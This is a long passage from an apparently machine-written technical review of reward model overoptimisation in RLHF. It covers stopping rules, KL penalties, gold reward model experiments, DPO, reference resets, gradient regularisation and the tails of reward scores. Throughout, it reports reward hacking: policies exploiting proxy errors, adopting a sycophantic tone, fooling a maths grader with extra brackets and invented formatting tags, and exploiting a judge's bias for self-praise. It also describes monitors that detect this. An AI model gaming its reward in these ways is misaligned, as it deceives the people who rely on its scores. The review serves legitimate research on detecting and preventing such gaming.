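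In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, V rose and then fell as optimisation got stronger. The fall tended to be larger and start earlier when the angle was wider. The number of states made no clear difference.

With the stopping rule, V never fell. This confirms the theorem more than it tests the rule's usefulness, because the experimenters built the proxies and could give the rule the exact angle. The more informative result is that stopping lost, on average, between 10% and 44% of the attainable true reward, depending on the environment.

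| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid, with rewards along a path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid, with rewards at the end | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random | 10% | 0.1% |

These results are for one of two ways of varying the strength of optimisation, and the other gave almost the same figures. Losses were smaller for small angles. Stopping early sometimes raised the final true reward, but it was worthwhile only when V would otherwise have fallen a lot. A line fitted to the cases where V fell implies that the rule broke even when the fall was about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies. For smaller falls, training to the end would have been better on average. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule for situations where avoiding a fall matters more than performance.

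### What the rule requires

The guarantee depends on θ. If the designer's figure is too high, training stops sooner than necessary, but V still never falls. If the figure is too low, V may fall as much as it would without the rule.

A commenter on the online summary by Karwowski and colleagues objects that the whole approach misses the main problem. The commenter argues that in the standard examples of Goodhart's law, the proxy does not approximate the goal at all once behaviour changes, as when Soviet factories met a target for the number of nails by making tiny useless ones. On this view, Goodhart's law is about failures of generalisation, and a bound on the angle assumes that such failures do not occur.

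The theorem still holds despite this objection, since it covers any proxy whose angle to the true reward is below θ, however badly the proxy fails in places. But the objection shows how hard θ is to estimate. Suppose a proxy is exactly right for 100 combinations of state and action, where the true rewards are all 1 or −1, and gives a reward of 10 for one further combination whose true reward is 0. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is then 45°, ignoring the projection onto the polytope. If the reference policy never reaches that last combination, checking the proxy on the policy's behaviour would find no error and suggest an angle of zero.

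Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. They also sketch a procedure that collects more information about V whenever the stopping rule is met, then continues with a better proxy and a smaller θ. They prove that this procedure ends at the best policy for V, provided the new information keeps shrinking θ towards zero.

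The other difficulty is scale. The rule requires the distance between successive occupancy measures. In large environments, designers would have to estimate this from samples, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. For language models, the states are all possible partial texts, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^940 texts of 200 tokens. Another commenter doubts that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent through a polytope. The proof that V never falls does not depend on steepest ascent, but without steepest ascent the rule may stop at a poor point.

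### Stopping rules in practice

Developers of large models use cruder signals. The easiest to obtain is the proxy itself, with training stopped when it levels off. *Critical-State RL* (2026) includes a small worked example where this does quite well. After a distance x, the proxy is U = 1 − e^(−x) and the true value is V = U − 0.15x. V peaks when the slope of U has dropped to 0.15, the same kind of condition as in Corollary 1. This happens around step 10, with V at 0.565. A stopping rule applied to noisy measurements of V ended training at step 9.2 on average, with V at 0.560. The same rule applied to U ended training at step 19.0, with V at 0.547. Training to step 60 would have lowered V to 0.449.

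In this example, the proxy is a good guide to when to stop because it flattens soon after V peaks. The training reward was no guide in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using another language model to check each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak checker, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward peaked within 25 steps of the end in all four main runs.

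A KL threshold also takes little effort to apply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that researchers watch KL divergence closely during training, partly because a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a run if KL grows too fast for several steps in a row. This rule is meant to abandon unstable settings early, and a steady drift into overoptimisation would not trigger it. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that a policy can pick up an easy exploit, such as a sycophantic tone, with very little effect on overall KL.

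Developers could instead fix the number of training steps in advance, based on earlier runs, but this can be unreliable. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on coding tasks with known loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited one. This step varied so much between runs with identical settings that the median of five runs missed the median of five others by 23.5% on average. Their simulator, which they fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, had a lower error of 11.3%. But it needs examples of the hacking, so it can't predict when models will exploit a loophole that nobody has detected. Stopping at the recorded step would also be late, since at least half of the responses are already exploits by then.

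### Held-out scores and human judgement

A more direct approach is to measure quality with something the optimiser is not trained on. The textbook describes splitting the preference data in half and fitting a reward model to each half. Developers train the policy against one model and watch for the point where the other model's score starts to fall. This can reveal errors specific to one half of the data, but not errors that both halves share, such as a preference for long answers among annotators, because those will raise both scores.

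Early stopping also depends on how often quality is measured and how many bad results to wait for. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulator with synthetic training curves. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, and in the rest it kept improving. The paper's rule stops a run after two consecutive falls in a held-out score and keeps the best checkpoint. It caught 99% of the runs that went bad and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A fixed stopping point wrongly ended 64.5% of the healthy runs, and waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38% of the bad ones.

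The rule saved 24% of the planned computing time with a measurement every 5% of the run, but less than 1% when measurements were 30% apart. The simulated score was true quality plus random noise, so these results apply to real training only if the held-out score falls when V does.

Mahmoud and colleagues show that a stopping rule based on a panel of judges may let training continue too long. They scored answers with a panel of three leading models, which used the same criteria as the checker in training. With a strong checker, the panel preferred the trained model to the original, so the rule would have let training continue. Judges without the criteria preferred the original and found the trained model's answers less accurate and less concise.

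Periodic human evaluation avoids some of these shared errors, but locating a peak takes many judgements. If people prefer the new model to the reference in 60% of comparisons at one checkpoint and 55% at a later one, developers need about 780 comparisons at each checkpoint for that drop to be twice its standard error. They would probably have to settle for a few widely spaced evaluations, and would then know only that the peak fell somewhere between two of them.

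### What a training log can reveal

Since outside measurements are expensive, several groups have looked for a stopping signal in the training run. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores checkpoints from the training log, accounting for how difficult each problem is for the current model. Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measure how much less likely those answers would be without the criteria. In all four runs, this gap stopped closing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The signal is a useful warning but an imprecise one, because 100 steps is a wide margin when the benchmark score peaked at step 200.

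Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show a limit of such methods. They consider training with an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They prove that the complete training record, including every response, score and gradient, has the same distribution whether all of the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, because the record depends on what the checker accepted, which is the same in both cases. No stopping rule can distinguish the two cases without further information about correctness, such as audits of individual answers. Karwowski and colleagues' rule uses θ as the further information.

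Detectors that read training logs can still work if they have an independent standard for what a good answer looks like. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to a language-model judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The policy began to exploit the bias at step 68 in the earliest run and step 478 in the latest, and it never did in two of the eight settings.

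They then gave the logs of the six affected runs to several detectors. The best was a language-model agent that could search the log and run calculations on it. It placed the start of the exploitation within 16 steps in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth. Two monitors that judged each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. The agent compared early and late responses, so it needed a log that extended past the start of the exploitation. Developers could use it to choose which checkpoint to go back to, but only after training for a while past that point.

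## Language-model experiments with a known true reward

Collecting enough human judgements to track the true value V throughout training is too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead defined V with a second, larger model, and many later experiments use the same design.

### A reward model in place of people

The experimenters treat the score of a large reward model, the gold reward model, as V. A language model writes pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model's scores determine which response in each pair counts as preferred. The experimenters fit a smaller reward model to these comparisons and use its score as the proxy U. They then optimise a policy against the proxy alone and score the results with the gold model. Gold scores are easy to obtain, so the experimenters can plot V against KL divergence at as many points as they like.

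In Gao and colleagues' version, the gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project to train models to follow instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and most of the policies had 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers held back a tenth of them for testing. The gold model always preferred the response it scored higher, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

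*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is much larger than the proxy to imitate the complexity of human preferences, which a network of limited size cannot capture.

But a gold model's scores can also differ from human judgement. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy scored a muddled answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge, while the gold model gave the tornado answer −0.34. The experiment is meant to expose this kind of error. Among 30,000 responses, the proxy scored an answer about a pothole highest, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than the sponge. Most people would surely prefer the sponge, so here the gold model is wrong too.

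The design therefore measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models may have correlated errors. If a policy exploits an error that the proxy and the gold model share, both scores rise, so the measured decline in V may be smaller than the one a person would see. Their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the trends might not hold for models that can.

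### The two fitted curves

Gold scores rose and then fell as KL grew, and simple formulas described the averages well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let a and b be positive constants fitted separately for each proxy and each method of optimisation. Then

V = d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N

V = d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how fast errors erode it. For best-of-N, the slope is a − 2bd, so V peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, V reaches its peak of 1.25 at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to the best of about 1,400 samples. With 60,000 samples, V is still 1.16. It returns to zero only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. With these constants, best-of-N can go far past the peak and lose little.

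For reinforcement learning, V peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of 55 nats, where V is 1.48.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and then tested it on up to 60,000, about 10 nats. It predicted the new gold scores accurately, which is better evidence than a good fit to old data. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker, because Gao and colleagues tried several forms and kept the one that extrapolated best. Its slope at zero is infinite, which cannot be right for light-tailed gold scores, because V can then rise by at most a fixed multiple of d. Both formulas also imply that V falls without limit at large d, which is impossible if the gold score has a lowest value. They summarize the measured range and are of little use for predicting what happens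 beyond it.

Larger proxies delayed the peak. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in b shift the peak a lot because it depends on b exponentially. With a = 0.6, reducing b from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from 16 nats to 55 and raises its height from 1.01 to 1.48.

Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons did not raise it at all.

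A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. If this holds for other policy sizes, developers could find a KL budget with a small policy and reuse it for a larger one, but a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence that it does.

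A KL budget chosen for best-of-N does not carry over to reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL for the same improvement. KL grows roughly with log N in best-of-N, and roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning without a penalty, since each step starts from where the last one ended. Some of that KL comes from changes that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, such as a new habit of phrasing. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score. They conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

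### What the KL penalty changed

Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set of runs, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, but the policy's gold score there was not measurably better than that of an unpenalised policy passing through the same KL during training. The penalty therefore affected V in the same way as early stopping.

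Exact natural policy gradient training on single outputs has the same property, as the previous section showed, but in that case the stopped and penalised policies are identical. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the stopped policies at the same KL. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that penalised training must therefore learn a different policy, even though in practice the penalty changes little compared with stopping at a KL threshold.

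The theory of the optimum suggests that the penalty raises the proxy score by discouraging changes that use up KL without raising U. This pushes training towards the exponentially tilted policy, which has the highest possible U for its KL. The additional U came with no additional V, so all of it was error. A developer who compared the two methods by proxy score would wrongly conclude that the penalty had helped.

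Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and they mostly used default values. The runs without an explicit penalty were also partly restrained, because the training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), implicitly penalises distance from a recent version of the policy. This slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. The implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit one, but they did not know why.

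A later gold-model experiment suggests that distance from the initial policy only roughly indicates where a proxy is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that models which responses the reward model's training data covers. With the KL penalties, gold scores rose consistently only near the initial policy, while the other method avoided overoptimisation even at larger KL. Apparently, a policy can move far in some directions and stay within the data but leaves it almost immediately in others, so a single KL limit has to be tight enough for those directions.

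### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues still found the same rise and fall in quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

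As KL increased, this win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model started getting worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well, so these data don't distinguish between the two formulas.

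V is less well defined here than in a gold-model experiment. People supplied the comparisons and GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline could reflect disagreement between them. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points, so a dip in a single run may be noise. The decline is much harder to dismiss as noise when it recurs across methods and model sizes, and it appeared again with a different model and dataset.

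Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons leaving much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The dataset contains two comparisons of the first two, with each preferred once, and the third response never appears. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, the DPO loss is minimized by any policy that also gives them equal probability. This includes a policy that produces each of them 1% of the time and the third response 98% of the time.

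An ordinary KL penalty would discourage that policy, because training measures the penalty on responses the policy produces. If the reference gave the third response 1% of the time, the KL divergence would be 4.4 nats. In DPO, β only scales the probability ratios of responses in the dataset, so the loss does not reflect the shift to the third response. In a small simulated environment with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

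The loss is also a poor guide to when to stop training. Among trained models of the same size, how accurately a model's implied rewards predicted preferences had almost no relation to its win rate. Adding a length correction changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

### How the budget should grow with the data

If errors come from having too few comparisons, a developer with more comparisons should be able to safely use a larger KL budget. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no simple rule for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain in V grows as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

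The rule comes from their ceiling on V, which stops rising once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), where p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. They also prove that some choice of comparisons and proxy comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when the data and the budget are both large. They therefore recommend increasing K in step with log M. A smaller budget would waste some of the data, and a larger one would let the policy exploit the proxy without raising the ceiling.

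With p = 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 adds only 4.6 nats to the useful budget and raises the ceiling by 45%. In practice nobody knows p, so developers can use the rule to decide how much to increase the budget as they collect more comparisons, but not what budget to start with.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a fixed language model and paired them off, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they ran best-of-N at many values of N and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

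For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) fitted these peaks with an R-squared of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. So the gain clearly grows very slowly with the amount of data, but the square root is much less certain, because √(log M) and log M have almost the same shape over this range of M. If we stretch the two curves to meet at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise.

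With noiseless labels, the square root fitted the two larger proxies significantly better than log M did. For the smallest proxy, the difference between the two forms was not statistically significant, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The growth was still slow when the experimenters drew the labels at random, with probabilities based on the difference in gold scores, which reversed a third of the labels.

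Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. As an alternative to best-of-N, they reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses exponentially by proxy score, which approximates the optimum under a KL penalty. Neither method can produce a response that the reference model would give less than about once in 8,192 samples, so the experiment excludes the very rare, badly overrated outputs that trained policies might find. The reported gains also depend on using the gold score to choose the best N.

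The theory limits how much V can gain but does not predict that V will decline. Above log(1 + 2pM) nats the ceiling is flat, and V could stay there however large the budget became. The proxy in the proof never causes overoptimisation, because it scores each response at its expected true value given the comparisons. Average U and average V are therefore equal for every policy, so raising one raises the other. A response that the comparisons give no information about gets an average score. V can fall only if the proxy is worse than this, for example because it gives such responses high scores.

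Developers can also gather new comparisons on the optimised policy's responses and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing a distance d into k such rounds would add b · d · log k to V. In the earlier example, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, three rounds would raise V at the peak distance from 1.48 to 3.1. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that each round starts where the last one ended.

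*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tried this with a gold model. Overoptimisation diminished from round to round as the reward models improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the base policy each round was the most robust approach, though it limited how far the policy could be optimised. Gao and colleagues' estimate does not cover that approach, because the distances no longer accumulate across rounds.

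### Moving the reference during training

All the KL penalties so far measure distance from the initial policy. Some developers instead reset the reference to the current policy at intervals. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which concerns long training runs for reasoning, explains that without resets the KL term may come to dominate the loss, after which the policy hardly changes. If resets fix only this problem, a weaker penalty should work just as well.

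The mathematics of the optimum supports this view. Suppose training reaches the optimum in every round between resets. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by e^(U/β), up to a constant. The second starts from the result and multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds,

P(x) ∝ Q(x) · e^(k·U(x)/β)

This is also the optimum of a single run with penalty strength β/k.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in practice by training models to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 comparisons. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

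| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets greatly improved three of the four models and made almost no difference to the fourth. With resets, the 1-billion-parameter model did better than the 2.8-billion-parameter model without them.

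Weakening the penalty did not have the same effect as resetting the reference. After 1,200 steps, or six rounds at β = 0.3, resetting has the same theoretical optimum as a single run at β = 0.05. Its proxy score was close to that of an ordinary run at β = 0.06, but its gold score was much higher. None of the fixed penalty strengths Ackermann and colleagues tried matched the resets at any KL. They also kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to β/2, β/3 and so on in successive rounds, which gives the same optimum as resets in every round. This did better than a fixed penalty but worse than resets.

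The result is possible because real training does not reach the optimum set by the reference and β, so the path it takes determines which policy it ends with. Many policies have about the same KL and average U but, because U = V + X, can differ greatly in V. The theoretical limits on gain and harm still hold, since they cover every policy at a given KL, but V can vary widely within them.

This also qualifies Gao and colleagues' finding that the gold score depends only on KL, which held when they varied the penalty strength with a fixed reference but fails when the reference moves. Their unexplained observation about PPO may be related, because PPO's implicit penalty, like a reset reference, measures distance from a recent policy.

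Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the proxy around the policy. If similar responses have similar true values, then when a tiny change to a response sharply raises its proxy score, most of the rise must be error. Policies that depend on such peaks are fragile, meaning that small changes to the model's parameters lose much of the reward. The researchers found that within each round the gradient (the direction and rate of steepest improvement) was large at first and shrank only after the proxy score had levelled off. As it shrank, the policy became less fragile and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own responses. The next round started from this better position. Longer rounds worked better, which fits the explanation, but they took more computing time.

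If flat regions are what matters, training could aim for them directly. Gradient regularisation does this by subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared size of the gradient, and it needs no reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues compared it with KL penalties on two tasks, general instruction following and school mathematics. For instruction following, GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the comparisons and judged the final responses, so it served as the gold model. For mathematics, V is whether the answer is correct, and the proxy added a small language model's grade for each answer to points for correct formatting.

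| Method | Instructions, 0.5B | Instructions, 1.5B | Instructions, 3B | Maths, 0.5B | Maths, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | – | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

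The instruction columns show win rates against reference responses, and the maths columns show accuracy. Gradient regularisation came first in every column. In the last column, training without any restraint left the model barely able to solve the problems. Models trained this way learned to fool the grader with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags.

The instruction results also differ from Gao and colleagues' in that adding a KL penalty improved on early stopping alone. These runs used early stopping based on win rate, and the penalty raised the final win rate by 4 to 9 points over no regularisation. The training algorithm may be part of the reason, since it made one update per batch of responses and so lacked PPO's implicit penalty.

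When a rule, rather than a language model, checked the mathematical answers, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, while gradient regularisation raised it to 56.2%. A penalty on distance limits learning even when the proxy is mostly right. The comparison is not entirely fair to the KL penalty, because the experimenters tuned neither method's strength for the mathematics tasks but did choose the learning rate for gradient regularisation from two options.

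The advantage of resets looks less general than the summarisation results suggest. On the instruction task, resets did slightly worse than an ordinary KL penalty for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and clearly worse for the 3-billion one. The theory behind gradient regularisation also assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and it covers only sharp errors. A reward model that overrates long answers everywhere could have a broad, flat region of error. Ackermann and colleagues did not observe this, but they acknowledge that their method could then steer a policy towards the error, and that a small gradient would be misleading.

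## How heavy the tails of real reward models are

In the gold-model experiments, the true value V rose and then fell as optimisation continued. In theory, this could happen because the errors are heavy-tailed, or because they are light-tailed but larger on bad responses. The distribution of a reward model's scores gives some evidence about which explanation is right, but samples rarely contain the scores that matter most.

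### How to measure a tail

A quantile plot, or Q–Q plot, shows each score against the value expected at its rank under a known distribution. The points lie on a straight line if the two distributions have the same shape. If the known distribution is exponential, the points curve upwards at the right-hand end when the scores have a heavy upper tail, and downwards when the tail is lighter than exponential.

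The Hill estimator reduces the tail to a number. It takes the k highest scores and averages the logarithm of their ratio to the next score down:

H = (1/k) · Σ log(U_i / U_(k+1))

For a power law in which the chance of exceeding t falls as t^−a, H is close to 1/a at any cutoff. For tails lighter than any power law, H falls towards zero as the cutoff rises. The table gives the values expected in a very large sample.

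| Scores used | Normal | Tail of e^(−√x) | Power law, t^−3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Top 1% | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The distribution in the middle column is heavy-tailed, but its Hill estimates fall just as the normal distribution's do. So a falling Hill estimate is evidence against a power law, but not against heavy tails in general.

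The estimate is also noisy. The top 0.1% of 30,000 scores is only 30 scores, which gives a standard error of about 18% of the estimate. Using more scores reduces the noise but brings in values from the middle of the distribution. H also depends on the zero point, which is arbitrary for a reward model. Subtracting two standard deviations from every score in the normal column would raise the top 1% estimate from 0.13 to 0.62.

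*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that such estimates can easily mislead. The study used toxicity scores, not reward models, and fitted a standard model of values above a high threshold. The model's shape parameter is 1/a for a power law and zero for a normal or exponential tail. Adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise this parameter from 0.69 to 0.97 with 2,000 prompts, but only from 0.91 to 0.92 with 30,000.

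The toxicity scores were probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Fitting them directly gave shape parameters of 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the shape parameters were between −0.18 and 0. One apparent difference between two language models showed up at only one of five thresholds.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy tail" in a different sense. It rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. Its advice to select more cautiously under heavy tails therefore applies to tails that are heavy in this sense.

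### Events too rare to sample

If an event never occurs in n independent samples, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 30,000 samples, that is one in 10,000.

Suppose one response in a million triggers a fault in the reward model and gets an error drawn from a power law, while all other errors are normal. A sample of 30,000 responses has a 97% chance of containing no such response, and every plot would then look normal. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for best-of-N. If two reward models differ only in how informative the top fraction δ of their scores is, they lead to nearly the same average V until N approaches 1/δ. A sample therefore can't show that best-of-N will keep improving once N exceeds the sample's size.

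A trained policy can produce such responses with little KL divergence. Even producing the one-in-a-million response every time requires only 13.8 nats, or 0.07 nats per token over 200 tokens.

Extrapolation is one way to estimate the tail beyond the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the probability of exceeding them, fits a straight line and extends it. The forecasts are often accurate, but the method assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the sample, which would not be true of the faulty reward model above.

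### Measured distributions of scores

Kwa and colleagues measured two openly available reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that the chat model Llama 2 7B-chat had written.

Pythia's scores on random tokens were close to normal. Starling's scores on the model-written texts were too, apart from a longer tail on the low side. On the exponential plot they bent downwards, and the Hill estimate never settled at a fixed value.

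Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, the exponential plot had an outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 for the highest scores but fluctuated elsewhere. A power law with a tail index of 5 would give 0.20, but so could a normal distribution with a suitable zero point. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the model-written texts because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens. This is reasonable, since their theorems are about the tail under the reference policy.

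To look beyond these samples, they ran an automated search that repeatedly altered a sequence to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts. The logarithm of its probability under Llama was −1,339.7. If a policy produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama, then

KL ≈ 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

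gain in average score ≈ 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.026

(Both formulas are printed in the paper with a minus sign instead of a plus, but its results are correct.) Keeping only the top 1.6 in a million of Llama's ordinary responses would use the same KL. If the scores were normally distributed, this selection would raise the average score by about 4.9 standard deviations. An optimiser with this KL budget would gain nothing by using the sequence instead.

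The sequence is a poor exploit mainly because it is so improbable. Its log-probability is about 10 nats per token, which makes it nearly as unlikely as a sequence of tokens picked at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000. It would need a score of about 1,300 to raise the average by one unit per nat. The search optimized only for high scores, so it may have missed plausible texts with somewhat lower scores, which a policy could exploit with far less KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues note that there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and that they can't rule out tails heavy enough for catastrophic Goodhart.

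The few measurements of newer reward models cover very little. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2 to score 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The middle of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Aouad and colleagues examined their gold model's scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and all four distributions had their longer tail on the low side. These results agree with those of Kwa and colleagues, but none of the samples is large enough to show much about responses rarer than one in several thousand.

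### From scores to errors

All of these measurements are of the proxy U, not the error X. If X and V are independent, a light upper tail in U implies a light upper tail in X, because a huge error on a response of ordinary value would produce a huge score. This doesn't follow without independence, because a response with an extremely low V can have an extreme error and still get an ordinary score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors could be heavy-tailed even when the score is light-tailed, though they don't expect this in practice.

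Catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense requires U itself to be heavy-tailed, so the measurements are evidence against it, at least as far into the tail as the samples reach. They are much weaker evidence about whether V will fall.

Light-tailed, independent errors should not make V fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true value causes the overoptimisation seen in experiments. Later work shows that a little dependence is enough to cause overoptimisation.

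Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that the scores of correct answers are normal with mean m_c and standard deviation s_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean m_w and standard deviation s_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-N improves at first. Eventually the highest-scoring wrong answer overtakes the highest-scoring correct one, at roughly

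N = exp( (m_c − m_w)² / (2(s_w − s_c)²) )

If scores for correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for wrong answers have a mean of 0, the crossover comes at about 260 samples when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, and at about 270,000 when it is 1.2. Both groups of scores are light-tailed, so a researcher could not foresee the crossover from a plot of all the scores together.

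Overoptimisation can occur even when scores are bounded. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a proxy that has the same distribution as V, uniform between 0 and 1, but ranks some responses wrongly. If the proxy ranks the worse half correctly and the better half in reverse order, no error exceeds 0.5. The paper's formula implies that V would still rise from 0.5 to a peak of 0.63 at a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats, fall to 0.55 by 2 nats and end back at 0.5. By contrast, a proxy that ranks only the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL.

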